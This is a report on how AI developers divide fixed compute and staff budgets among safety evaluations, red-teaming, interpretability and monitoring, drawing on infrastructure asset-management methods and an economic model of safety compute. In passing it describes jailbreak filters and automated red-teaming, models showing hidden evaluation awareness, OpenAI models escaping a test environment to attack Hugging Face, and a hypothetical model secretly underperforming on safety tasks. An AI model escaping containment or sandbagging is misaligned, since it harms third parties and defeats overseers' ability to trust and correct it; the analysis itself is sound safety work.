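# Allocating fixed compute and staff budgets across competing AI safety mitigations

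## The decision and the terms it needs

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, set aside some of their computing capacity and staff to keep those models from causing serious harm. They use these resources to test models before release, look for ways around their safeguards, study their inner workings, and monitor them in use. These activities share a limited supply of chips and specialists, so someone has to decide how much each one gets.

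The decision is hardest when the budget shrinks. Suppose the head of a safety team learns in December that next year's allocation has 15 percent less compute (time on AI chips) and 15 percent fewer people. Many projects fail if they are trimmed. For example, a monitoring system that covers only 85 percent of traffic leaves the rest open to anyone who finds the gap. So although cutting every project by 15 percent would be easier, the safety lead has to choose which activities to stop altogether and defend that choice.

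Developers already make such choices, mostly without publishing their reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a partial exception because it logs changes to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security projects by four and a half months and moved the resources to a long list of more ordinary security improvements, from which it expected a greater safety benefit. In October it reported that it no longer routinely checked samples of training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a recent re-run again flagged nothing.

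Both reasons are sensible, but the roadmap gives no cost for these activities and no estimate of the risk that each one removes, so an outsider cannot tell whether it would have been better to cut something else. The overlap with existing reviews points to duplication, but a check can also find nothing new for years because the failure it guards against is rare.

### Four kinds of safety work

The activities that compete for a safety budget differ in what they produce, whether they mainly use compute or staff time, and when they use those resources.

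| Activity | What it produces | Main resource | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | A measurement of what a model can do or tends to do | People to build tests, chips to run them | Once for each test, then again for each model |
| Red-teaming | Working attacks on a model or its safeguards | People, increasingly chips | For each model and each new version of the safeguards |
| Interpretability | Knowledge of a model's internal workings, and tools based on it | Researchers, plus chips to train the tools | Once for each method, then again for each model |
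| Monitoring | A decision to pass, block or escalate each exchange | Chips, plus people who investigate alerts | For each user request, as long as the model is in service |

Developers use evaluations, which are tests under set conditions, to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Estimating a time horizon takes a lot of human work. METR rates each task by how long human testers take to finish it, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated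 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Models cannot yet take over the design work. When METR asked them to devise new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

Once the tests exist, most of the cost is compute, and it recurs with every model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reported that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is under two dollars a run, but running a frontier model through a single benchmark once can cost $2,829. Some of this cost is avoidable, because in another comparison the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the software around the model. A speaker in FAR.AI's *Rising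 Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

Limiting the compute used for evaluations can also make a dangerous model look safer than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *More compute, more capability* that tests with modest limits on an agent's compute understate what models can do on cyber tasks. Time is also short for some testers, who told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks.

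*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) defines red-teaming as adversarial testing. Testers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model or get past the filters around it. This has mainly required the testers' time. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming (roughly one person's working year) and 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's latest filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons requests. The testers found one high-risk vulnerability.

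That cost is starting to move from people to compute. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of developing an internal method that would match the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. By October it had one. Anthropic tested its automated system on eight bounty questions against three generations of biological-weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic did not state the compute bill, and a safety lead could not assume the same saving for other kinds of attack, but for this kind a large human effort now looks hard to justify on cost.

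Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model between input and output, and it increasingly produces tools as well as explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Because both start as copies of the model under study, a developer has to train a new pair for each model. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, in cases where the model did not mention it in its output.

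Much interpretability work produces useful results later than the other three activities, if at all, so it is an obvious target for a cut. Research leads have responded by favouring work that should produce results sooner. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's team moved from a long-term effort to understand models fully towards work that may help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues, in part, that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output will miss more. Smith and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a change similar to Anthropic's by late 2025.

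Monitoring checks a model in use, and its cost rises with every request. The simplest design has a second language model read everything. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. Their alternative at Google DeepMind starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads activations the main model already computes. The system passes requests with low probe scores and flags those with high scores. A language model reads only the requests in between, fewer than one in ten. In tests on cyberattack requests, this cascade did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the inference cost. However, probes trained on short texts often fail on long ones, and training on long texts directly costs more than ten times as much.

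Anthropic's work on jailbreak filters shows how far a mitigation's compute overhead can fall. Its first filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent, but added 23.7 percent to compute costs. A stronger version that read both sides of the conversation raised the compute needed by half again. Anthropic then put a probe in front, and the overhead dropped to about 1 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper describing the system, reports a fortyfold saving over the stronger version. The probe builds on interpretability research, so a developer that cut interpretability some years ago to protect monitoring might now be spending much more on monitoring.

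Monitoring also needs staff. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic treated real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate measures, alongside threat intelligence and rapid response. Investigating a coordinated attack means looking for patterns across many users, and the company hopes to automate most of this work by January 2027.

Because of these differences, a safety lead cannot freely exchange compute for staff. Cancelling a human red-team exercise frees almost no chips, and switching off a compute-heavy classifier frees few researchers. When both are cut, one usually runs out first. This *binding resource* determines what the team can keep. If a team has idle chips but nobody to write new evaluations, its binding resource is staff, whatever its budget in dollars.

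### How infrastructure owners approach the choice

Owners of roads, dams, pipelines and power grids have faced a similar problem for decades. Their assets wear out at different speeds, they rarely have the money to renew them all, and ministries, regulators and customers expect them to justify their choices. The discipline that deals with this problem, infrastructure asset management, covers the inspection, maintenance, upgrading and eventual renewal of assets after construction. According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards body, the international standard ISO 55000:2024 treats asset management as balancing costs, opportunities and risks against the performance an owner wants. The standard counts staff, software and hardware as assets, so it already applies beyond physical infrastructure.

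In practice the discipline consists largely of keeping records and requiring owners to explain their choices. The OECD's *Guidelines*, written for Egyptian officials who assess public investments, break it into ten steps. The owner lists its assets and keeps up-to-date information on their condition, cost and risks. It predicts their condition at the expected level of funding and how far that will fall short of its goals. It then chooses and justifies maintenance methods, and ranks its priorities by organisational goals, asset value, risk of failure and the data it has. The owner also checks whether existing controls are enough for each risk or new ones are needed. It identifies which assets depend on each other, since a bridge, for example, may carry a water main and a power line as well as traffic.

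The *Asset Management Manual* from the World Road Association (PIARC) advises road authorities to identify critical assets separately and examine them in more detail. These are assets whose failure would do great harm, even if it is unlikely. A large tunnel in decent condition is one example, and it would rank low on a list sorted by wear. The manual also lists alternatives to reducing a risk, which are to tolerate it, transfer it to somebody else, or end the activity that causes it. An AI developer has the same options, at least in principle, since it can delay a model or withdraw a feature that it lacks the resources to make safe.

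### The basic terms, with three bridges

We can define the terms with an invented example. A town has $1 million and three worn bridges, each of which would cost $900,000 to repair.

| Bridge | Yearly chance of failure | Harm if it fails | Baseline risk per year | Chance after repair | Risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River bridge | 2% | $10 million | $200,000 | 1% | $100,000 |
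| Mill bridge | 5% | $3 million | $150,000 | 0.5% | $135,000 |
| Footbridge | 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | 1% | $45,000 |

*Risk* here is likelihood times consequence, the usual formula in PIARC's manual. The river bridge has a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would cost $10 million, so its risk is $200,000 a year. Risk expressed in money is called *monetised risk*, and British energy network companies report the risk of their equipment this way. *Baseline risk* is the risk at the start of the budget period with existing measures in place, such as the inspections the town already pays for. The three bridges have a combined baseline risk of $400,000 a year.

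A *mitigation* is an activity meant to lower the likelihood or the harm of a bad event, such as each of the town's bridge repairs. *Residual risk* is what remains after a given set of mitigations. Repairing the river bridge, which has the highest baseline risk, leaves a residual risk of $300,000 a year, while repairing the mill bridge leaves $265,000. The mill bridge is the better choice because its repair reduces risk more, even though the river bridge is more dangerous. A safety lead who funds work on the most frightening threat without asking how much the money would reduce the risk makes the same mistake as a town that chooses the river bridge because it is the most dangerous.

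The town still has $100,000. Suppose that a weight limit on the river bridge, enforced by cameras, costs exactly that and lowers the yearly chance of failure from 2 to 1.5 percent. This cuts the residual risk by another $50,000 a year, to $215,000. The mill repair and the weight limit form a *portfolio*, the set of mitigations that one budget pays for together. The town had to compare sets that fit the budget to find this answer, and would have missed it by looking only for the worst bridge or the best single repair. The large Californian utilities have to make a related comparison when they show their regulator how much risk each measure removes for its cost.

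Now suppose the town spends the last $100,000 on a closer inspection of all three bridges. The inspection does not change any probability in the table. It is a *foundational activity*, work that supports mitigations but does not itself lower likelihood or harm, and it helps the town only if the findings lead to a better repair. In AI safety, monitoring that blocks dangerous requests is a mitigation, while most evaluations and much red-teaming and interpretability work are closer to the inspection. These activities would score zero in a ranking by risk removed unless the ranking also counted the decisions they improve.

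### Dividing a budget and setting its size

The town took its $1 million as given. How large a budget should be is a separate question from how to divide it, and people often confuse the two when they argue about AI safety spending. The size of the budget depends on what else the company could do with its resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or make models safer. In his starting scenario, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, customers 45 percent and safety research 5 percent. He asks whether the compute for more safety research should come from capability research or from customers. He quotes Anthropic calling its compute "a single, fungible pool", so the trade-off is real. Executives decide how to make it, sometimes by reorganising the safety teams.

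The safety lead has to decide how to divide the budget, and infrastructure owners' methods mostly address that question. Answering it can also show that the total budget is too small. PIARC asks road agencies to estimate the cost of keeping their assets within their *risk tolerance*, the largest residual risk that those who bear it, or their regulator, will accept. If even the best portfolio the budget can buy exceeds that tolerance, dividing the money differently won't help, and the agency needs a larger budget or fewer assets.

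Before a safety lead can say what a cut removes, the company has to decide whether monitoring comes out of the safety budget or counts as a cost of serving customers. Using Gan's shares, a monitoring system that adds 23.7 percent to the compute for serving customers would need chips equal to about 11 percent of the company's total, which is twice the share for safety research. A system that adds 1 percent would need less than half a percent of the total.

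## How large a developer's safety budget is and who sets it

AI developers publish very little about what they spend on safety. The most specific figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that covers where the company's compute goes. According to Gan, Anthropic's figures put safety at about 6 percent of research compute in one week of 2026. Anthropic's filing to go public implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If research used most of the other 73 percent, safety had about 4 percent of the total. This estimate is rough, because it combines a week of chip use with six months of spending, and the 73 percent also covers free users and internal use. Still, it suggests that a company gains little by cutting safety compute, since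 taking 15 percent from a budget of that size would free well under 1 percent of its chips.

Anthropic had a political reason to publish the figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reported that they came out days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, so outsiders could use it to check whether a company had slowed down.

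In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every developer publish a breakdown of its compute, for example every two weeks, and have an outside auditor verify it. In their invented example, capability research takes 64 percent of compute, classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, and research that does little to make models more capable takes another 4 percent. They count work that improves both safety and capability as capability research, so a company with a broader definition of safety would report a larger safety share for the same work. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the safety research share in their example. Audits with that much error could reveal a large shift towards capability research, but they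 would miss a 15 percent cut to safety.

Figures for staff are even scarcer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, breaks down spending at three developers but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* instead estimates three companies' priorities from what they publish. Finke says the method's biggest fault is that it counts every publication equally, although a short blog post takes far less work than a year-long project. A company could also raise its score by writing up more of its safety work, without hiring anyone.

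### OpenAI's pledge and its reorganisations

In 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety compute, to Superalignment, a team it had set up to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes the promise as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. Gan describes it more narrowly, as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. The difference is large for a company that keeps buying chips. If its compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's stock is a tenth of next year's and a fortieth of the stock three years from now.

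The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", which suggests that compute was its main constraint despite the pledge. Staff soon became scarce too. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI's work on the safety of future, more general AI.

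In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. A joint head can move chips from research to safety quickly, but can also move them the other way without having to persuade anyone outside the research organisation.

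Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Nobody disputes that different senior staff now handle different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The effect on the budget depends mainly on whether someone still compares a measure against cyberattacks with one against biological weapons. If each leader defends a separate allocation, a cut is likely to fall equally on all the allocations, whatever each one contributes.

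In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants. His main complaint, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), is that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

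A nuclear plant's owner pays for backup pumps and backup power even though they stand idle in most years. In an AI developer's budget, a second safeguard against the same threat is easy to cut because it looks like duplication.

### When developers buy the most safety for their money

A large safety budget does not help much if the developer spends it on the wrong things. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI models safely, describes in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* when to expect a developer to spend well. It starts by assuming that safety measures make a model slower, more expensive or less useful, and that a developer will give up only so much usefulness. Somebody who wants more safety can then either invent measures that reduce usefulness less or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness.

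Redwood Research describes two kinds of developer that would pick the measures with the largest safety gain for the resources they use. One shares the concerns of safety advocates but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks it would be disastrous if a competitor that is a year behind caught up. The other cares less about these risks but will make concessions to its own safety-minded staff, up to some limit. If those employees can choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that reduce risk most. Because they work at the company, they can also see whether it keeps its word.

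This picture fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is safe. A company that wants to calm critical employees will choose whatever calms them with the fewest resources. Outside risk assessors have to make arguments that their audience finds reasonable, so a company that wants a good assessment will work on the risks that suit such arguments. A law may require a particular measure, which its drafters had to choose in advance and chose partly because inspectors could check it. In all these cases, a measure's chances of being adopted depend on how visible and popular it is as well as on how much risk it removes. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur and thinks the second is plausibly more important.

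Suppose that a safety lead has to drop either a published red-teaming exercise or a monitor on the company's own coding agents. If the safety lead ranks the two by risk removed, the monitor may come first, but outsiders will notice if the exercise disappears, so executives who worry about outside opinion might overrule the ranking. The safety lead can at least show them how much extra risk that choice would leave.

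A regulator could avoid this problem by capping the total risk and letting the developer find the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Redwood Research doubts this will happen. It expects developers to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent chance of AI takeover per year, which no regulator would knowingly accept. If an assessment put a developer under the cap, Redwood Research would suspect the assessment was wrong. It instead advises favouring techniques that outsiders can verify even at a company that is not very committed to them. In its view, these include AI control, which means measures that should prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it.

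### Why utilities may overspend and AI developers underspend

Power companies in California face the opposite complaint. The Utility Reform Network (2025), a consumer group, told the state's utilities regulator that the companies have every incentive to reduce risk too far, because they pay for safety work with money from customers who cannot switch to another supplier. It added that utilities earn profits on the capital they invest, so an expensive engineering project can be better for shareholders than a cheap one.

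The group's example is burying overhead power lines. Covering the wires with insulation may be more cost-efficient, but burying them also removes the need to trim trees. This protects shareholders from the financial risk of negligent trimming, and customers pay for the work. The group campaigns for lower bills, and it argues from incentives without showing how much utilities overspend. It also notes that the incentive should change once the regulator has fixed the budget, because a utility then gains from doing the approved work efficiently. In practice, special accounts that let utilities recover overspending weaken this effect.

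An AI developer pays for safety out of its own revenue or its investors' money, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had kept whatever money it saved by not building a stronger test environment. Developers also lose customers and reputation when their systems fail, so they have good commercial reasons to prevent frequent, visible failures, but much weaker ones to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm strangers.

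| | Californian utility | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for safety work | Customers, through their bills | The company and its investors |
| Who suffers from a failure | Residents, customers and shareholders | Users, the public, other companies and, in part, the developer |
| Who approves the budget | The state regulator | The company's executives |
| Likely bias | Too much spending, especially on capital projects | Too little, especially on rare and widespread harm |

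A utility gains if its regulator believes that its equipment is dangerous and that an expensive project will fix it, whereas an AI developer gains if people believe that its models are already safe. An outsider should therefore check whether a utility's estimates overstate risk and whether a developer's understate it. Some laws now require developers to provide resources for their safety work, but none of the developers in this comparison has to justify its safety budget in public as a utility does.

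The consumer group's remedy could work for both. The group wants the regulator to set several possible budgets and each utility to show which portfolio removes the most risk at each level. A developer's board could ask the safety lead for the best portfolio at 85, 100 and 115 percent of the current budget, to see how much the risk reduction would change with a cut or an increase.

### Gan's model of who should pay for more safety compute

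Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research during a "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts, 18 months later if nobody slows it down. Gan starts the period with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and has total compute double every six months.

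The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Each month with a capable model adds some danger, as does each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). The total danger over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Safety compute has diminishing returns. At the initial 5 percent share, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

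Gan imagines a regulator who tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible without reducing the value customers get by too much. Gan calls the largest allowed reduction the *service budget* and sets it at 11.5 percent of the value customers would otherwise get during the takeoff period. Because value rises with the square root of compute, customers can give up about 22 percent of their compute within this budget. Their share of compute falls from 45 to 35 percent, and the safety share rises from 5 to 15 percent.

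If the shares stay constant, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of all compute on safety and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. Early use works better because knowledge gained early reduces the danger in every later month, and customers lose less at the start, when models are weaker and chips fewer. This suggests that a cut to safety compute now does more harm than an equal cut later. A later cut could do more harm if stronger models made safety research much more productive, but in Gan's scenario productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period.

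Whether the chips for extra safety work should come from customers or capability research depends on how much compute customers could use when that period ends. Taking a unit of compute from capability research removes about 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn before each new level of capability. But it also delays better models and the day when capability research ends and customers can use its chips. This second delay does more harm the more of those chips customers could use. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent of all compute. If customers could eventually use more than that, the compute for extra safety work should come from them now; otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

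The answer depends on the starting shares and the size of the service budget. When capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it is the smaller sacrifice, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's figure was 73 percent in early 2026, but that includes some compute for free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64 percent. Once the service budget exceeds about 30 percent, customers have so little compute left that capability research should give up compute as well.

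All of these probabilities depend on assumed risks. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the early-spending plan lowers it to 14 percent. Gan assumed that a pause would cut the cumulative hazard by the same proportion whatever the starting probability, so the plan cuts it by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. The size of the fall therefore depends largely on a judgement about how well safety research works. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see and enforce every allocation, which would require audits at least as thorough as those Dean and Larsen propose.

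### How far compute can replace staff

Gan's model doesn't include staff. It nearly triples the share of compute for safety research without adding researchers, which helps only if the existing team can use the extra chips or if AI models can do the work themselves. AI models already do some of this work. For example, Anthropic's automated red-teaming does the work of many outside testers. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

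A safety lead would like to know how many researchers a given amount of compute can replace. The best evidence for AI research in general may be in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's work. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about what it meant, so even a safety lead with full access might not get a clear figure from it.

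A model's results on other research may also not carry over to safety work. In an invented example, a model completes 50 of 100 coding tasks in capability research, and the safety lead plans on the same rate for safety research. Some of the safety tasks look harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors. If training has made the model avoid such work without openly refusing it, its results might be weaker, and it might complete only 35 of 100 tasks. The team would get 30 percent less than it planned for and might not find out why.

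A model's open refusal would be much easier to plan around than hidden underperformance, because the safety lead could give the task to a person. More compute might not make up for hidden underperformance, since a model that discards a working solution once can do so again on the next attempt.

Compute can replace people most safely where success is easy to check. When an automated red-teaming system finds a working jailbreak, anyone can confirm it by running the attack again. But if it finds nothing, the filter may be strong or the model may not have tried very hard. The same doubt applies when a model searches for flaws in a monitor or for signs of deception in another model. To resolve it, a team can present some of the tasks as capability research, repeat others with a different model, and have people redo a sample by hand. These checks use some of the staff time that switching to compute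 was supposed to save.

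## Residual risk as infrastructure owners calculate it

The opening example gave the chance of failure for each of its three bridges. A real owner has to estimate such figures for thousands of assets, most of which have never failed, and a regulator has to be able to check them. Electricity companies in Great Britain and California both multiply a likelihood by a consequence measured in money, but the British method starts from the condition of each piece of equipment, while the Californian one starts from a bad event, such as a wildfire.

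### From an inspection to a probability in Britain

Britain's distribution network operators (DNOs), which run the local power lines and substations, share one set of rules, the *DNO Common Network Asset Indices Methodology* (2021). The energy regulator, Ofgem, approved the current version, 2.1, for April 2023 to March 2028. It covers 61 types of equipment and fixes nearly all the parameters, so two companies with the same information about the same kind of pole should get the same result. The main exception is that a company may adjust the score of a make or type it knows to be unusually reliable or unreliable, if it documents the change. The method counts only failures caused by the equipment's own condition, not damage from vandalism or careless digging.

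The first step is a health score, which runs from 0.5 for new equipment to 10 for equipment in extremely poor condition. Age gives a starting value:

Initial score = 0.5 × e^(β × age), where β = ln(5.5 / 0.5) / expected life

The expected life is the number of years before significant deterioration should begin, which corresponds to a score of 5.5. Sea air, altitude and heavy use can shorten it. The rules cap the age-based score at 5.5, so a company cannot declare an asset worn out based on age alone. Inspections and tests then raise or lower the score, and some results also set a minimum or a maximum. If a good result and a bad one conflict, the bad one takes precedence.

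Two of the methodology's examples use the same 40-year-old transformer, 5 km from the coast. Transformers of its type normally have an expected life of 60 years, but the location reduces this to about 54.5, and age alone gives a score of 2.9. In the first example, tests find nothing wrong and the score stays at 2.9. In the second, levels of dissolved gas in the transformer's oil have risen sharply, which suggests internal damage, and the oil is in poor condition. A multiplier based on the test results raises the score to 4.7, and the condition of the oil then sets a minimum of 5.5, nearly double the score in the first example.

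The second step turns the score into a yearly probability of failure:

Probability of failure = K × [1 + C×H + (C×H)²/2 + (C×H)³/6]

H is the health score. Any score below 4 counts as 4, because failures of healthy equipment come from installation faults and random events. C is 1.087 for every type of equipment. K differs by type and is 0.00029 for the pole in the methodology's worked example.

The GB DNOs set K so that the formula, applied to all the equipment of one type in the country, predicts as many failures as the companies recorded in an average year. They chose C so that equipment in the worst condition is ten times as likely to fail as new equipment. The average failure rate therefore comes from data, but the tenfold difference is an assumption, and it is the same for poles, cables and transformers. Setting the constants this way does not test whether the scores identify the assets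 that later fail.

### From a failure to a sum of money

The third step estimates what a failure would cost. The methodology adds up four costs, and gives a typical value of each for every type of equipment. For a pole that carries an 11-kilovolt line, at 2020/21 prices, they are:

| Cost of one failure | Typical value |
|---|---|
| Repair or replacement | £1,913 |
| Harm to people | £200 |
| Harm to the environment | £90 |
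| Customers without power | £1,930 |
| Total | £4,133 |

The typical failure of a 132-kilovolt transformer costs £564,721, as much as the failure of 137 poles. Companies adjust these values for each asset's surroundings. In one of the methodology's examples, the failure of an 11-kilovolt switchgear unit serving 800 customers would cost £25,382. The failure of an otherwise similar unit serving a single commercial customer would cost £19,013, because fewer people would lose power.

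The safety figure includes a deliberate bias. The companies multiply the chance of an injury or death by a standard value for preventing one, and then by 6.25, because Britain's safety regulator says that the greater the risk, the more an owner should favour safety. The regulator does not prescribe the factor, but suggests that it is unlikely to exceed 10. The factor raises the value of preventing a death to about £11 million. Without it, the safety cost of the pole would be £32.

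The last step multiplies probability by consequence to get monetised risk. The pole in the worked example scores 5.5 today, and the methodology forecasts a score of 7.57 in five years if nobody replaces it. If a failure of this pole costs the typical £4,133, the figures are as follows.

| | Health score | Yearly chance of failure | Monetised risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pole today | 5.5 | 1.75% | £72 |
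| Old pole in five years | 7.57 | 3.95% | £163 |
| New pole | 0.5, counted as 4 | 0.83% | £34 |

Replacing the pole today removes £38 of risk in the first year, only about half of the total, because even a new pole can fail. The residual risk is £34 a year.

### Why Ofgem counts the benefit over 30 years

Suppose the new pole costs £2,000. It removes only £38 of risk in the first year, but it will stand for decades, while the old pole would have kept getting worse. By the fifth year, the difference in risk between them is £129 a year. Counting only the current year's risk leaves this out and makes almost any long-lived investment look like a waste of money.

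Ofgem used such a single-year measure for local electricity networks until March 2023. The current rules instead add up the risk in the current year and the following 30 years, and discount each future year by 3.5 percent, the rate the Treasury recommends for public projects:

Long-term risk = cost of failure × the sum over all years i of [probability of failure in year i / 1.035^i]

For the old pole this comes to roughly £11,000. A new pole whose score stays below 4 throughout has a long-term risk of less than £700. Replacing the pole therefore removes more than £10,000 of risk, compared with £38 on the old measure, and easily justifies its cost.

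The new figure of £11,000 is the benefit of replacing the pole now compared with never replacing it. The real alternative is usually to replace it a few years later, and the benefit of acting now instead of in five years is much smaller. About two-thirds of the £11,000 comes from the second half of the period, when the old pole's score has reached the forecast limit of 15 and the formula gives it a 25 percent chance of failing each year. Over the whole period, the formula predicts about five failures of the pole. Some would be minor, since the method also counts early-stage faults, but no company would leave a pole in that state for 15 years.

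Companies do not report the exact risk of each asset to Ofgem. They sort assets into five bands by health and four by the cost of failure, and report the same typical risk for every asset of one type in the same pair of bands. This makes reports easier to compare, but it creates jumps at the edges of the bands. Under the older single-year measure, if a typical 11-kilovolt pole's health score had gone from 5.4 to 5.5, the pole would have moved up a band and its reported risk would have risen from £39 to £90, although its calculated risk would have risen by only about £3.

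Ofgem's *Modifications to RIIO-2 Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM) Methodologies* (2026) describes the Network Asset Risk Metric as a common approach to estimating monetised risk and the benefit of work on the network. Each company forecasts its risk at the end of the budget period with and without the planned work, and Ofgem holds it to the difference as a target. Because the risk from all equipment is measured in pounds, a company can replace fewer transformers and more poles and still show that it removed as much risk as it promised. A safety lead who wanted to move resources from red-teaming to monitoring would need a similar common unit to make the same argument.

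Gas and high-voltage transmission companies have their own versions of the metric. After reviewing them against 51 criteria, Ofgem proposed in February 2026 to approve a set of changes. The gas distribution changes include a new section on long-term risk, which covers discounting and how long the benefit of a repair lasts.

### What the 2026 draft changes

The electricity companies have drafted version 3.0 for the budget period from April 2028 to March 2033. The Energy Networks Association's *DNO CNAIM V3.0 Methodology Changes Explained* (2026) lists six new groups of equipment, including batteries, pole-mounted transformers and the overhead wires between poles. The companies planned to agree on the new version before submitting their final business plans in December 2026.

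The two changes with the largest expected effect both concern how fast equipment will deteriorate. One lets companies adjust their assumptions about future ageing for climate, and the other sets a minimum rate of ageing. The current method bases this rate partly on an asset's condition, so equipment that looks unusually good for its age is also forecast to decline slowly. Under the draft, the assumed rate would be at least half the normal rate for assets more than ten years old, and at least the full normal rate for younger ones. The association rates both changes as "high" impact, meaning they affect many assets across several groups or move more than 10 percent of results between risk bands, although the equipment itself would be no safer or more dangerous.

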